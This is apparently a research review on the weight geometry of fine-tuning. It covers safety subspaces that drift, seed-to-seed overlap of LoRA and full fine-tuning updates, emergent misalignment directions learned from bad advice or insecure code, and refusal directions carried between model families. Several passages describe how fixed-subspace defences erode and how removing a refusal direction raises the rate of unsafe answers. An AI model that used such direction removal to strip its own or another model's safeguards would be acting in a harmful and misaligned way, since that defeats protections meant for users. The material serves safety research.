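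A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions may rotate as the weights change. If the safety loss were instead $4(y + x^2/2)^2$, it would still be sensitive only to $y$ at the origin. A defence that holds $y$ at zero would let $x$ grow to $t$, and the safety loss would again be $t^4$. Recomputing the sensitive direction at every small step would keep the weights close to the curve $y = -x^2/2$, where the loss is zero. So the curvature account gives good reason to expect protection from a fixed subspace to wear off as fine-tuning continues, but it does not prove that this must happen or show how soon it would.

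Springer and colleagues do treat rotation in an appendix, again for training without projection. They call its effect a minor correction, but it grows with $t^2$, as fast as the drift, so their result holds only if the drift is larger than the correction. The proof of the $t^4$ law also leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is bigger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the law needs a further condition to make that term vanish.

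The experiments test the static part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. Some of this concentration is automatic, because at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero when the matrix is built from 100 gradients. They then scored fine-tuning updates by $\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$, computed block by block, for seven datasets and two small models. Under full fine-tuning, ordinary tasks scored lower than the harmful datasets and lower than most of the seemingly harmless datasets that made models harmful. However, the score grows with the size of the update, so a large change in any direction could raise it.

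With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm, which matters because so many of the projection defences are for LoRA. Some LoRA runs also did not damage safety. On the five-point harmfulness scale, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after learning either mathematics or dialogue summaries. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that its drift depends more on $Hg$, which would have taken too much computation to calculate. Nobody has therefore measured the $t^2$ drift itself in any language model. It is also unknown whether the sensitive directions are exclusive to safety, since $F$ came only from safe answers and the same directions might be just as sensitive for mathematics.

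## Do separate training runs change the same part of the weights?

None of the experiments on safety subspaces repeated an alignment run and compared the two weight updates, so we don't know whether a second run would produce the same subspace. Researchers have made that comparison for other kinds of fine-tuning, mostly on mathematics, reasoning and general instructions. The results differ between the input and output sides of a weight matrix, and between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

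### The first comparison of LoRA seeds

In 2021, Hu and colleagues trained LoRA updates of rank 8 and rank 64 on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They computed an overlap score between the leading directions of the two updates' $A$ matrices, which are applied to each layer's input. In layer 48 of 96, the top direction was largely shared, with a score above 0.5, while the others mostly were not. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds also shared some leading directions, whereas two random matrices shared none.

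"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" suggests that the top directions are the useful ones and that the rest may be mostly noise accumulated during training. Its task scores are consistent with this. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, rank 1 scored 73.4 per cent and rank 64 scored 73.5.

The noise may have been there from the start, however, because any direction of $A$ that training leaves alone is still part of its random first draw. The ranking of $A$'s directions is also partly arbitrary. As *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out, any invertible matrix $R$ gives

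$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A),$$

so one can stretch some of $A$'s directions and shrink others, compensate in $B$, and have exactly the same update. The space spanned by all of $A$'s rows does not change, but its "top" directions can. It is safer to compare the singular vectors of the product $BA$.

### Why LoRA runs agree on only one side

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, using rank-32 LoRA on 144 attention matrices. Two SFT runs with different seeds produced weight updates with a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. But the leading output directions of the two runs had a cosine of 0.99, and the leading input directions had a cosine of 0.07.

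The first training step explains most of this. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full weight matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate. Since $B$ starts at zero, one step of plain gradient descent gives $B = -\eta\, G A^{\top}$, and the update is

$$BA = -\eta\, G A^{\top} A.$$

If the gradient is a single outer product, $G = u v^{\top}$, the update's output direction is $u$ for every seed. Its input direction is $A^{\top}A v$, which is $v$ multiplied by a random matrix that differs between runs. For rank $r$ and input dimension $d$, the input directions from two runs have an expected cosine of roughly $r/d$, or about 0.01 for rank 32 and this model's width of 2,560. The measured value is somewhat higher, presumably because training also changes $A$.

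Updates that are almost perpendicular can still have the same effect on the training inputs. Suppose those inputs all lie along $v = (1, 0, 0)$, and two runs end with the same output direction but with input directions $(1, 4, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 4)$. The cosine between the updates is 1/17, or about 0.06, but both have the same effect on $v$. They differ only on inputs that have a second or third component.

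Real runs behave much like this. When Nikolich and colleagues interpolated between the updates from their two seeds, the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares LoRA updates from 15 seeds in models tuned to predict brain activity. Updates from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions correlated at 0.934.

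A low cosine similarity between two LoRA safety updates would therefore be poor evidence that the runs had learned different safety mechanisms. The example also suggests that two models that refuse the same ordinary requests might not resist the same jailbreaks, because an unusual prompt may have components that the training inputs lacked.

### Different methods from the same start

Nikolich and colleagues also varied the training method while keeping the seed fixed. SFT used all the solutions, right or wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) used only the correct ones, and RIFT weighted solutions by correctness. DFT multiplied the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. Offline GRPO weighted each solution by its score relative to other solutions to the same problem. The table compares the top ten output directions of each update with those of SFT, using the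 median over the 144 matrices.

| Method compared with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 6.7° | 36° |
| RIFT | 8.2° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | 18.5° | 76° |
| DFT | 26.7° | 85° |
| DPO | 54.6° | 90° |

For random ten-dimensional subspaces in matrices of this size, the smallest angle would usually be about 80 to 85 degrees and the largest nearly 90.

Every method's subspace overlaps with SFT's to some extent, as measured by the smallest angle. Even for DPO, about a third of the squared length of its closest direction lies in SFT's subspace. The largest angle can be high even for very similar updates, because it depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the ranked list of directions. Suppose two almost identical updates contain the same 11 directions, but the tenth in one is the eleventh in the other. Their top-ten subspaces then have nine angles of 0° and one of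 90°. This is why RFT can have a largest angle of 36° but an overall cosine of 0.977 with SFT, since the cosine gives most weight to the strongest directions.

The median smallest angle between DPO's update and SFT's is 54.6°, so the two updates are not orthogonal at every singular direction. Nikolich and colleagues interpret the largest angles as showing that they are.

The DPO comparison has a bigger problem, because DPO's update was 13 times smaller than SFT's and principal angles don't account for size. DPO's weak directions therefore count as much as SFT's strong ones. DPO also trained at a tenth of the learning rate, on about 1,800 pairs of answers instead of about 75,000 solutions. Changing SFT's learning rate tenfold gave an update with a cosine of only about 0.55 with the original, so some of the gap between DPO and SFT probably isn't due to the loss function.

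DPO's small update also barely changed what the model could do. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model scored 94.0 per cent before this training, 94.2 after DPO and 87.6 after SFT. DPO's score was high mostly because the model was already good at these problems and DPO changed it little. Since SFT made the model worse and DPO had little effect, the angles between their updates don't show that the two methods taught the same skill through different weight changes.

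The same caution applies to reinforcement learning on the model's own solutions. Online GRPO gave an update about a tenth the size of SFT's, and the cosine between the two was 0.025. DAPO is a close variant of GRPO, but the cosine between their updates was −0.16, even though both runs started from the same model. The methods differ partly in clipping, a rule that discards the contribution of tokens whose probabilities have already moved too far. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) argues that clipping can rotate the gradient as well as shrink it. The GRPO and DAPO runs also trained on different solutions, since each model generated its own.

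### Repeating full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has no random starting matrix, so both sides of the update are free to agree. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the attention and MLP weights of two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code. Each run had one repeat, with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. These are the overlap scores for the top 16 output directions:

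| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, repeated | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, repeated | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, repeated | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Repeated runs agree far better than chance and better than runs on different data. The ordering is the same on the input side. But half or more of the subspace usually changes from one run to the next. The repeats changed both the seed and the data sample, so runs on identical data might agree more closely. The top 16 directions are also a small part of each update. In Qwen's instruction update, the strongest direction held 4.2 per cent of the energy, and most of the rest was spread over many weaker directions.

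Altaf then ran DPO twice on Qwen and added a control run that swapped the labels on a random half of the preference pairs, leaving no consistent preference to learn. The two real runs overlapped by 0.28. The real run and the control overlapped by 0.27, although the model from the real run ranked the better answer higher in 65 per cent of new pairs and the model from the control did so in only 51 per cent.

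The control had an advantage because it used the same prompts and answers as the first run, while the repeat used a new sample. A repeat on the same sample might have overlapped by more than 0.28, and the excess would be evidence of the preferences' effect. Even so, most of the agreement between the two real runs could have come from training on that kind of text, regardless of the preferences. An overlap of 0.3 between two safety runs could have the same explanation.

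### The same weights or the same direction

Separate reinforcement learning runs appear to overlap more in the weights they change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged in released models, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for SFT. They used DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning, to test whether separate runs change the same weights. For each run, the table gives the share of its changed weights that the other run also changed.

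| What differed | Shared weights | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Data | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found a similar pattern in five released models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one block of the network, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along rows and columns. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines where reinforcement learning makes visible changes, whatever the data or algorithm.

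Small changes to a weight may not be visible in the stored model. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a number format with only eight significant bits, in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.01 changes the stored value, but adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 does not, because the result rounds back to 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes this effect in reinforcement learning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that more than 99.4 per cent of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model changed in a higher-precision copy, while the changes in the bf16 copy looked sparse.

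Rounding alone could produce the overlap between seeds. Two runs from one base model start with the same large weights, and rounding erases small changes to them. Suppose 39 per cent of the weights are too large for any change to survive rounding, and each run changes a random 60.5 per cent of the rest. Each run then changes about 36.7 per cent of all weights, and 60.5 per cent of those also change in the other run, which matches the overlap Mukherjee and colleagues found. A fairer estimate of chance overlap would use random weights with the same magnitudes as those that changed.

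Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software accumulates changes at higher precision. But the final weights are still in bf16, which rounds away any total change that is too small. They also rotated the base model's weights without altering what it computes, and the overlap disappeared. This fits their account that the base model's geometry steers the updates, but it also fits rounding, since a rotation changes which weights are large.

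Knowing that two updates change the same weights tells us little about whether they point in the same direction. Two updates can change exactly the same weights by equal and opposite amounts, which gives complete overlap and a cosine of −1. A set of changed weights also doesn't define a small subspace. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

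Counting shared positions ignores the signs of the weight changes, which account for almost all of an update's effect on the model's outputs. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) estimated how much released DPO and reinforcement-learning updates alter a model's output probabilities, then randomly flipped the signs of the individual changes while keeping their sizes and positions. The real updates had at least 260 times the effect of the scrambled ones, and in one case nearly 10,000 times.

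Shiromani also repeated an actual alignment stage, the DPO training of OLMo 2 1B, twice with different data orders. Both updates were within 1 per cent of the released update's size. After rounding to bf16, they left 47.8 and 47.9 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 47.9 per cent in the release. Their effect on the output per unit of weight change was within 4 per cent of the original's. The recipe evidently reproduces both the size of the weight change and the strength of its effect. But two perpendicular updates could also match on these measures, so comparing the re-runs' directions still requires the cosine and principal angles between them.

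Measuring how far each run rotates the base weights' singular vectors doesn't compare the runs with each other either. Jin and colleagues found that SFT and reinforcement learning rotate these vectors by similar amounts, while Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotates them less.

These comparisons also require the right base model. Altaf found that the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model is not the parent of the released SFT model. The cosine similarity between their weights is 0.00, compared with 0.995 between the SFT model and a checkpoint published on a separate branch. The difference between the two unrelated models still had singular values much like those of a real update, so only comparing the weights directly would reveal the mistake.

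### The missing experiment on safety training

A search of arXiv found no studies that compare safety updates across seeds. The nearest match, by Ponkshe and colleagues, compares updates from different kinds of training. Altaf and Shiromani's repeated DPO runs are the closest in method, but they used general preference data.

The missing experiment is to train one base model on one safety dataset with at least five seeds, changing only the data order. Full fine-tuning would be better to start with, because LoRA's random initialization makes the input sides differ regardless of what the runs learn. For each pair of runs, the researchers would report the energy share and every principal angle on both sides of each matrix, and compare them with chance. They would also need two kinds of reference run from the same base model, one trained on ordinary instructions and one on the safety prompts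 with refusals and helpful answers assigned at random. If two safety runs overlap no more with each other than with the reference runs, the shared part isn't specific to safety.

A functional swap would show whether the shared part matters. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the updates from two seeds, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto their leading output directions. The researchers would build two models,

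$$W_0 + P_2\Delta_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_0 + P_1\Delta_2,$$

and compare how often each refuses new harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The first keeps the part of the second run's update that lies in its own subspace, and the second keeps the part that lies in the first run's. If they behave alike, and a projection onto a reference run's subspace does worse, the first run has found a subspace that the second also uses for refusal. The number of directions should be small enough that $P_2\Delta_2$ restores only some of the refusals, or a ceiling effect could hide a difference. The same swap on the input side would use projections to the right of $\Delta_2$.

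Chang and colleagues may already have done some of the training. Their 150 models include 75 pairs that share a base model and safety data and differ only in the seed of the safety training. With those weights and the base models, researchers could measure the angles and run the swap without training new safety models, though they would still have to train the reference runs.

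## Misalignment learned from different datasets

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model shows after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or code with security flaws. Because these datasets cover different subjects, researchers can use them to test whether training runs produce similar directions simply because they use similar text. If unrelated datasets all move a model along one direction, that direction probably reflects misbehaviour rather than medicine or programming.

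In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

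These rates depend on a judge model, which scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In most of the studies below, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores under 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text out of the count.

### One direction from several kinds of bad advice

The main claim that different datasets lead to one direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned one Qwen2.5 checkpoint with LoRA separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, then computed each model's misalignment direction by difference in means. According to Nadaf, the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Random directions at that model's width of 5,120 would typically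 have a cosine of about 0.014.

The directions also had similar effects. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and removing it at a single layer cut them to 4 per cent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent.

All three datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers, so they are more alike than they look. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the subject of the training data from the task, such as tutoring or giving a critique. Misalignment carried over easily from one subject to another when the task stayed the same, but much less from one task to another. Agreement between medical and financial advice is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between medical advice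 and code would be.

### A persona subspace in the model before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing its writer as reckless and once after describing the writer as careful. The answer's wording is identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the description. Nadaf repeated this for questions about medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four leading directions of the differences in each domain as that domain's "persona subspace".

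The overlap score between domains averaged 0.513 and ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 across pairs. Random four-dimensional subspaces would score 4/5120, or 0.00078. This comparison used four sets of prompts in a single unaltered model, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning on different datasets does.

The ratio of 657 to chance also overstates how special the persona subspace is. Nadaf ran the same procedure with two other contrasts, writing style and topic, and those subspaces also overlapped across domains, by 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic. Much of the persona score could therefore come from the procedure, since changing the instructions before a text may move activations in similar ways whatever the instructions are about. The shared persona subspace is still mostly separate from the other two, which supports Nadaf's claim better. It overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.182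 and with the shared topic subspace by 0.097.

A second measurement compares models trained on different data. Nadaf took three published fine-tunes of the same checkpoint, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and measured how each had shifted the activations. After Nadaf subtracted a component that any such shifts would share, the agreement between the three shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same form. The subtraction barely changed the result. Models fine-tuned on good medical, financial and sports advice would be a stricter reference than random weight changes, which involve no training, because they would show how much of the 0.90 comes from learning to give short advice.

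The persona subspace comes from a released chat model, so Nadaf can't tell whether pretraining or alignment training produced it. The early persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo 3 make pretraining a plausible source.

### What happens when training cannot use the subspace

To test whether the subspace matters, Nadaf removed it from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, but not when evaluating the model afterward.

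| Training on risky financial advice | Broadly misaligned answers | Bad advice in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The figures for broad misalignment come from three training seeds and 83 questions, so the contrast is not due to one lucky training run. Adding the persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent while the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect.

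The last column of the table shows that the model also failed to learn the bad financial advice, which makes the result harder to interpret. The removal may have prevented the learning itself, not just its spread to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges this and adds that the two columns aren't independent, because both depend on the judge's alignment score, so anything that raises alignment everywhere lowers both. The random subspace is also a weak control, because it probably held a much smaller share of the model's activity than the persona subspace.

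The model may also have learned to give bad advice only when a subspace of its activations was removed. It was trained with the subspace removed, but Nadaf tested it with the subspace restored. Testing it with the subspace still removed would show whether it had learned to give bad advice.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran a similar experiment with insecure code. According to Nadaf, removing a persona direction throughout LoRA training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random direction only reduced it to 4.4 per cent. The model kept the narrow coding skill, which suggests that one can sometimes prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning the task. But Drake and Eberstadt also found that, in one case, steering a model away from the direction during training on bad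 medical advice raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 per cent. Removal sets the model's position along the direction to zero, while steering away can push it far to the other side. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training then overcompensates.

Removing the persona subspace from an already misaligned fine-tuned model eliminated 36 per cent of the misaligned answers, whereas Soligo and colleagues eliminated about three quarters with a single direction at a single layer. Their direction came from a fine-tuned model and Nadaf's subspace from the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have used or built something that the subspace doesn't contain. The two studies also used different test questions, which may explain part of the gap.

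### Activations and weights

Applying the same projection to the gradient instead had almost no effect on misalignment in Nadaf's experiment. The projection prevented the trained matrices from writing into the persona subspace, but 26.6 per cent of the model's answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction.

Training can shift activations along a direction even when the weight update is restricted from writing to it. Suppose the second coordinate of the residual stream represents a reckless persona, and the restriction stops training from changing what a layer writes there. Training can still make that layer add 3 to the first coordinate. If a later layer, with its original weights, adds the first coordinate to the second, the persona coordinate also rises by 3. Removing the direction from the activations blocks this indirect route too, because the removal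 applies to everything earlier layers have contributed.

Two other measurements fit this account. Soligo and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.04 between the misalignment direction and what a rank-one LoRA update wrote into the residual stream. In the published fine-tunes that Nadaf examined, about 0.3 per cent of the update lay inside the persona subspace. If that is a share of the squared entries, a random subspace of the same 12 dimensions would hold 12/5120, or 0.23 per cent. Subtracting the part inside the persona subspace did not selectively reduce misalignment.

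The weight changes inside the subspace have some effect. When Nadaf kept only those changes, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5 per cent of the time.

In another test, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the output matrices of three layers in the original model and then measured the subspace again. About 97 per cent of the new subspace lay inside the removed one, and adding the persona direction had at least as much effect as before. Nadaf describes the structure as having re-formed, but there was no training between the two measurements that could have rebuilt it. The edit changed less than 1 per cent of those matrices, and the other layers continued to write into the same part of the residual stream. This shows that the edit was too limited to remove the structure, though another weight edit might still work.

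Weight updates from different datasets may still share directions. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues report in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) that training on different narrow harmful tasks changes overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. Nadaf similarly built an eight-dimensional subspace from the output sides of the three published updates and found that a new fine-tune put roughly a hundred times as much of its change there as chance would predict. But the new model was trained on reckless financial advice, as was one of the three models used to define the subspace. Preventing the new fine-tune from writing to that subspace lowered its misalignment rate only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent.

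### Shared attention heads

Models that share a direction could still produce it with different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for common components in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. They focused on attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

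For every head in the first 23 layers, they copied the head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were random, the expected number of such heads would be $368 \times (5/368)^3$, or 0.0009. All the top-five heads were in the last six of these layers, where a head may affect the measurement more directly. Counting only the 96 heads in those layers raises the expected number to 0.014, still far below three.

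Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. These are the shares of misaligned answers on nine questions, with 70 as the minimum coherence score:

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

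The selected heads clearly matter in the financial and sports models, but they matter less in the medical model, where most of the misalignment remains. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another, the copies restored 59 to 119 per cent of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers.

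This is better evidence of a common mechanism than a cosine between directions, but the three models shared more than a checkpoint. Haseeb and Tahir used seed 0 for every run. If that seed also set LoRA's starting matrices, the models began with the same random $A$, which would make their updates more alike on the input side regardless of the data. Haseeb and Tahir also computed every direction from the same pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, so some of the agreement could come from those texts. Repeating the ranking with new seeds, and in a model trained on good medical advice, would show whether these heads are specific to misalignment or are the ones that change most easily.

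### Does the agreement come from the data or from the checkpoint?

Every comparison so far uses fine-tunes of a single released checkpoint. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so the results may agree because the starting model responds to many datasets in the same way. Suppose each dataset shifts the activations by the sum of a common vector of length 3 and a dataset-specific vector of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two shifts is then 9/10, which matches the agreement Nadaf found but doesn't show what the common vector represents.

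Nadaf's own results suggest that the general effects of fine-tuning can be large. Training on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 on average, and training on a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. But only 1.0 per cent of answers were misaligned after the harmless data, compared with 26.9 per cent after the bad data. An internal measure can therefore change mostly for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

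A shared checkpoint is not enough to produce agreement, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models on several datasets. They also rewrote some of the data as programming tasks that kept the original content. These are the average cosines between the resulting misalignment directions:

| Starting model | Datasets | Cosine |
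|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter more than its subject. Bad medical advice and a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos have little in common, but the directions learned from them agree closely when both datasets are conversations. This could mean that training on unrelated subjects produces the same misalignment, or that training on short conversations has much the same effect whatever they contain. Fine-tuning a model on harmless conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

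Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice. The model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.30 per cent. These results conflict with the idea that all datasets produce the same misalignment direction, although the table has no random direction for comparison. Some of the low cosines may also reflect noise, because the versions trained on code were less misaligned, which made their directions harder to measure.

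The OLMo results also limit what we can conclude from Nadaf's overlap of 0.513. In that study, the persona subspace for code overlapped with the others about as much as the others overlapped with each other. If fine-tuning always followed this subspace, training on insecure code and on medical advice should produce similar directions, but in OLMo it doesn't. The models differ, so a direct test would measure both the subspace overlap and the similarity between the fine-tuning directions in one of them.

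The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-one LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The shift in activations had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction under LoRA and −0.10 under full fine-tuning, so training on the same data moved the model in opposite ways along that direction. Both cosines are small, and even under LoRA only about 3 per cent of the shift's squared length lay along the persona direction.

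Misaligned behaviour also varies with the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning one model on different narrow datasets produced different patterns of misalignment across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

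The opposite experiment keeps the data the same and changes the starting model. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained small models from four families on the same insecure code and mapped the direction from each into the others. In six of the 12 pairings, the mapped direction substantially reduced stray code in answers to ordinary questions. But random directions or ones at right angles worked about as well, so there is no good evidence that the families share a direction. The families also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and stray code is a poor measure of harmful intent.

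To separate the effect of the data from that of the checkpoint, researchers would need to vary both in one experiment. They could take base models from several pretraining seeds, like those of Chang and colleagues, and give each the same alignment training. They would then fine-tune copies of each model on bad medical advice, on insecure code and on a harmless version of each dataset. The answers should have matching lengths, since Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that length differences could make a model appear to realign rapidly. The most important comparison would be between directions from different bad datasets in different base models, after a rotation fitted on neutral prompts.

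| Comparison | If the agreement is peculiar to one checkpoint | If bad data produce it in any such model |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, two bad datasets | High | High |
| Same base model, bad and harmless data | High if any fine-tuning has this effect | Low |
| Different base models, two different bad datasets | Low | High |

All the evidence for convergence so far belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. A high value in the third row would also fit Nadaf's view that a persona structure exists before fine-tuning, if each pretraining run produces a similar one. Drake and Eberstadt found weak evidence in a related case. When they moved a persona direction between two models that shared pretraining but not later training, 2.83 per cent of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

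Chang and colleagues' models may be too small for this comparison. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds, mostly at the largest sizes. If the small models don't become misaligned, they will have no misalignment directions to compare.

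## Comparing refusal across model sizes and families

Unlike models that differ only in their pretraining seed, released model families also differ in width, number of layers and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Layer 20 may be halfway through one model and a quarter of the way through another, and the same request may end in different tokens. We therefore have to define "the same" before we can ask whether two families have the same refusal direction.

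### Existence, correspondence and mechanism

Researchers make at least three different claims about shared refusal directions, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Existence: every family has some direction that controls refusal | In each model, removing or adding the direction changes refusal far more than matched random directions do |
| Correspondence: a fitted map carries one model's refusal direction to the other's | The map works even when the fitting data contain no contrast between harmful and harmless requests |
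| Shared mechanism: the models compute refusal in the same way | Corresponding components produce the direction from the same inputs, and the same interventions have the same effects |

There is good evidence that refusal directions exist across model families. Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in each of 13 transformer chat models, and Bosco and Srinivasan found such directions in other architectures. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and updates a running summary of the text at each token. RWKV-6 keeps a different kind of running summary, and Zamba2 combines state-space layers with a few attention layers. Amplifying a model's own refusal direction cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98.0 to 5.0 per cent in Falcon-Mamba and from 47.5 to 27.5 per cent in RWKV-6.

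Codestral-Mamba, a model for writing code, is an exception. A linear probe could detect harmfulness from its activations almost perfectly, but the model rarely refuses. Amplifying the direction did not make it refuse at any strength that kept its output coherent. A model can evidently represent harm without a working refusal direction.

### Carrying refusal between architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan tested correspondence by running the same harmful and harmless requests through pairs of models and fitting maps to the paired activations. They first used ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large entries. They mapped each source model's refusal direction into the target model, removed it there, and measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

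| Source and target | Nothing removed | Target's own direction | Mapped direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral-7B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
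| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The mapped direction had a large effect every time, but the random control is weaker than it looks. Bosco and Srinivasan mapped a random direction the same way, then subtracted the result's component along the target model's refusal direction. Before they added this step, the effect in Mistral had not looked specific to refusal. The subtraction keeps refusal out of the control, but it also means the control can't show how often the map turns an arbitrary direction into a refusal direction.

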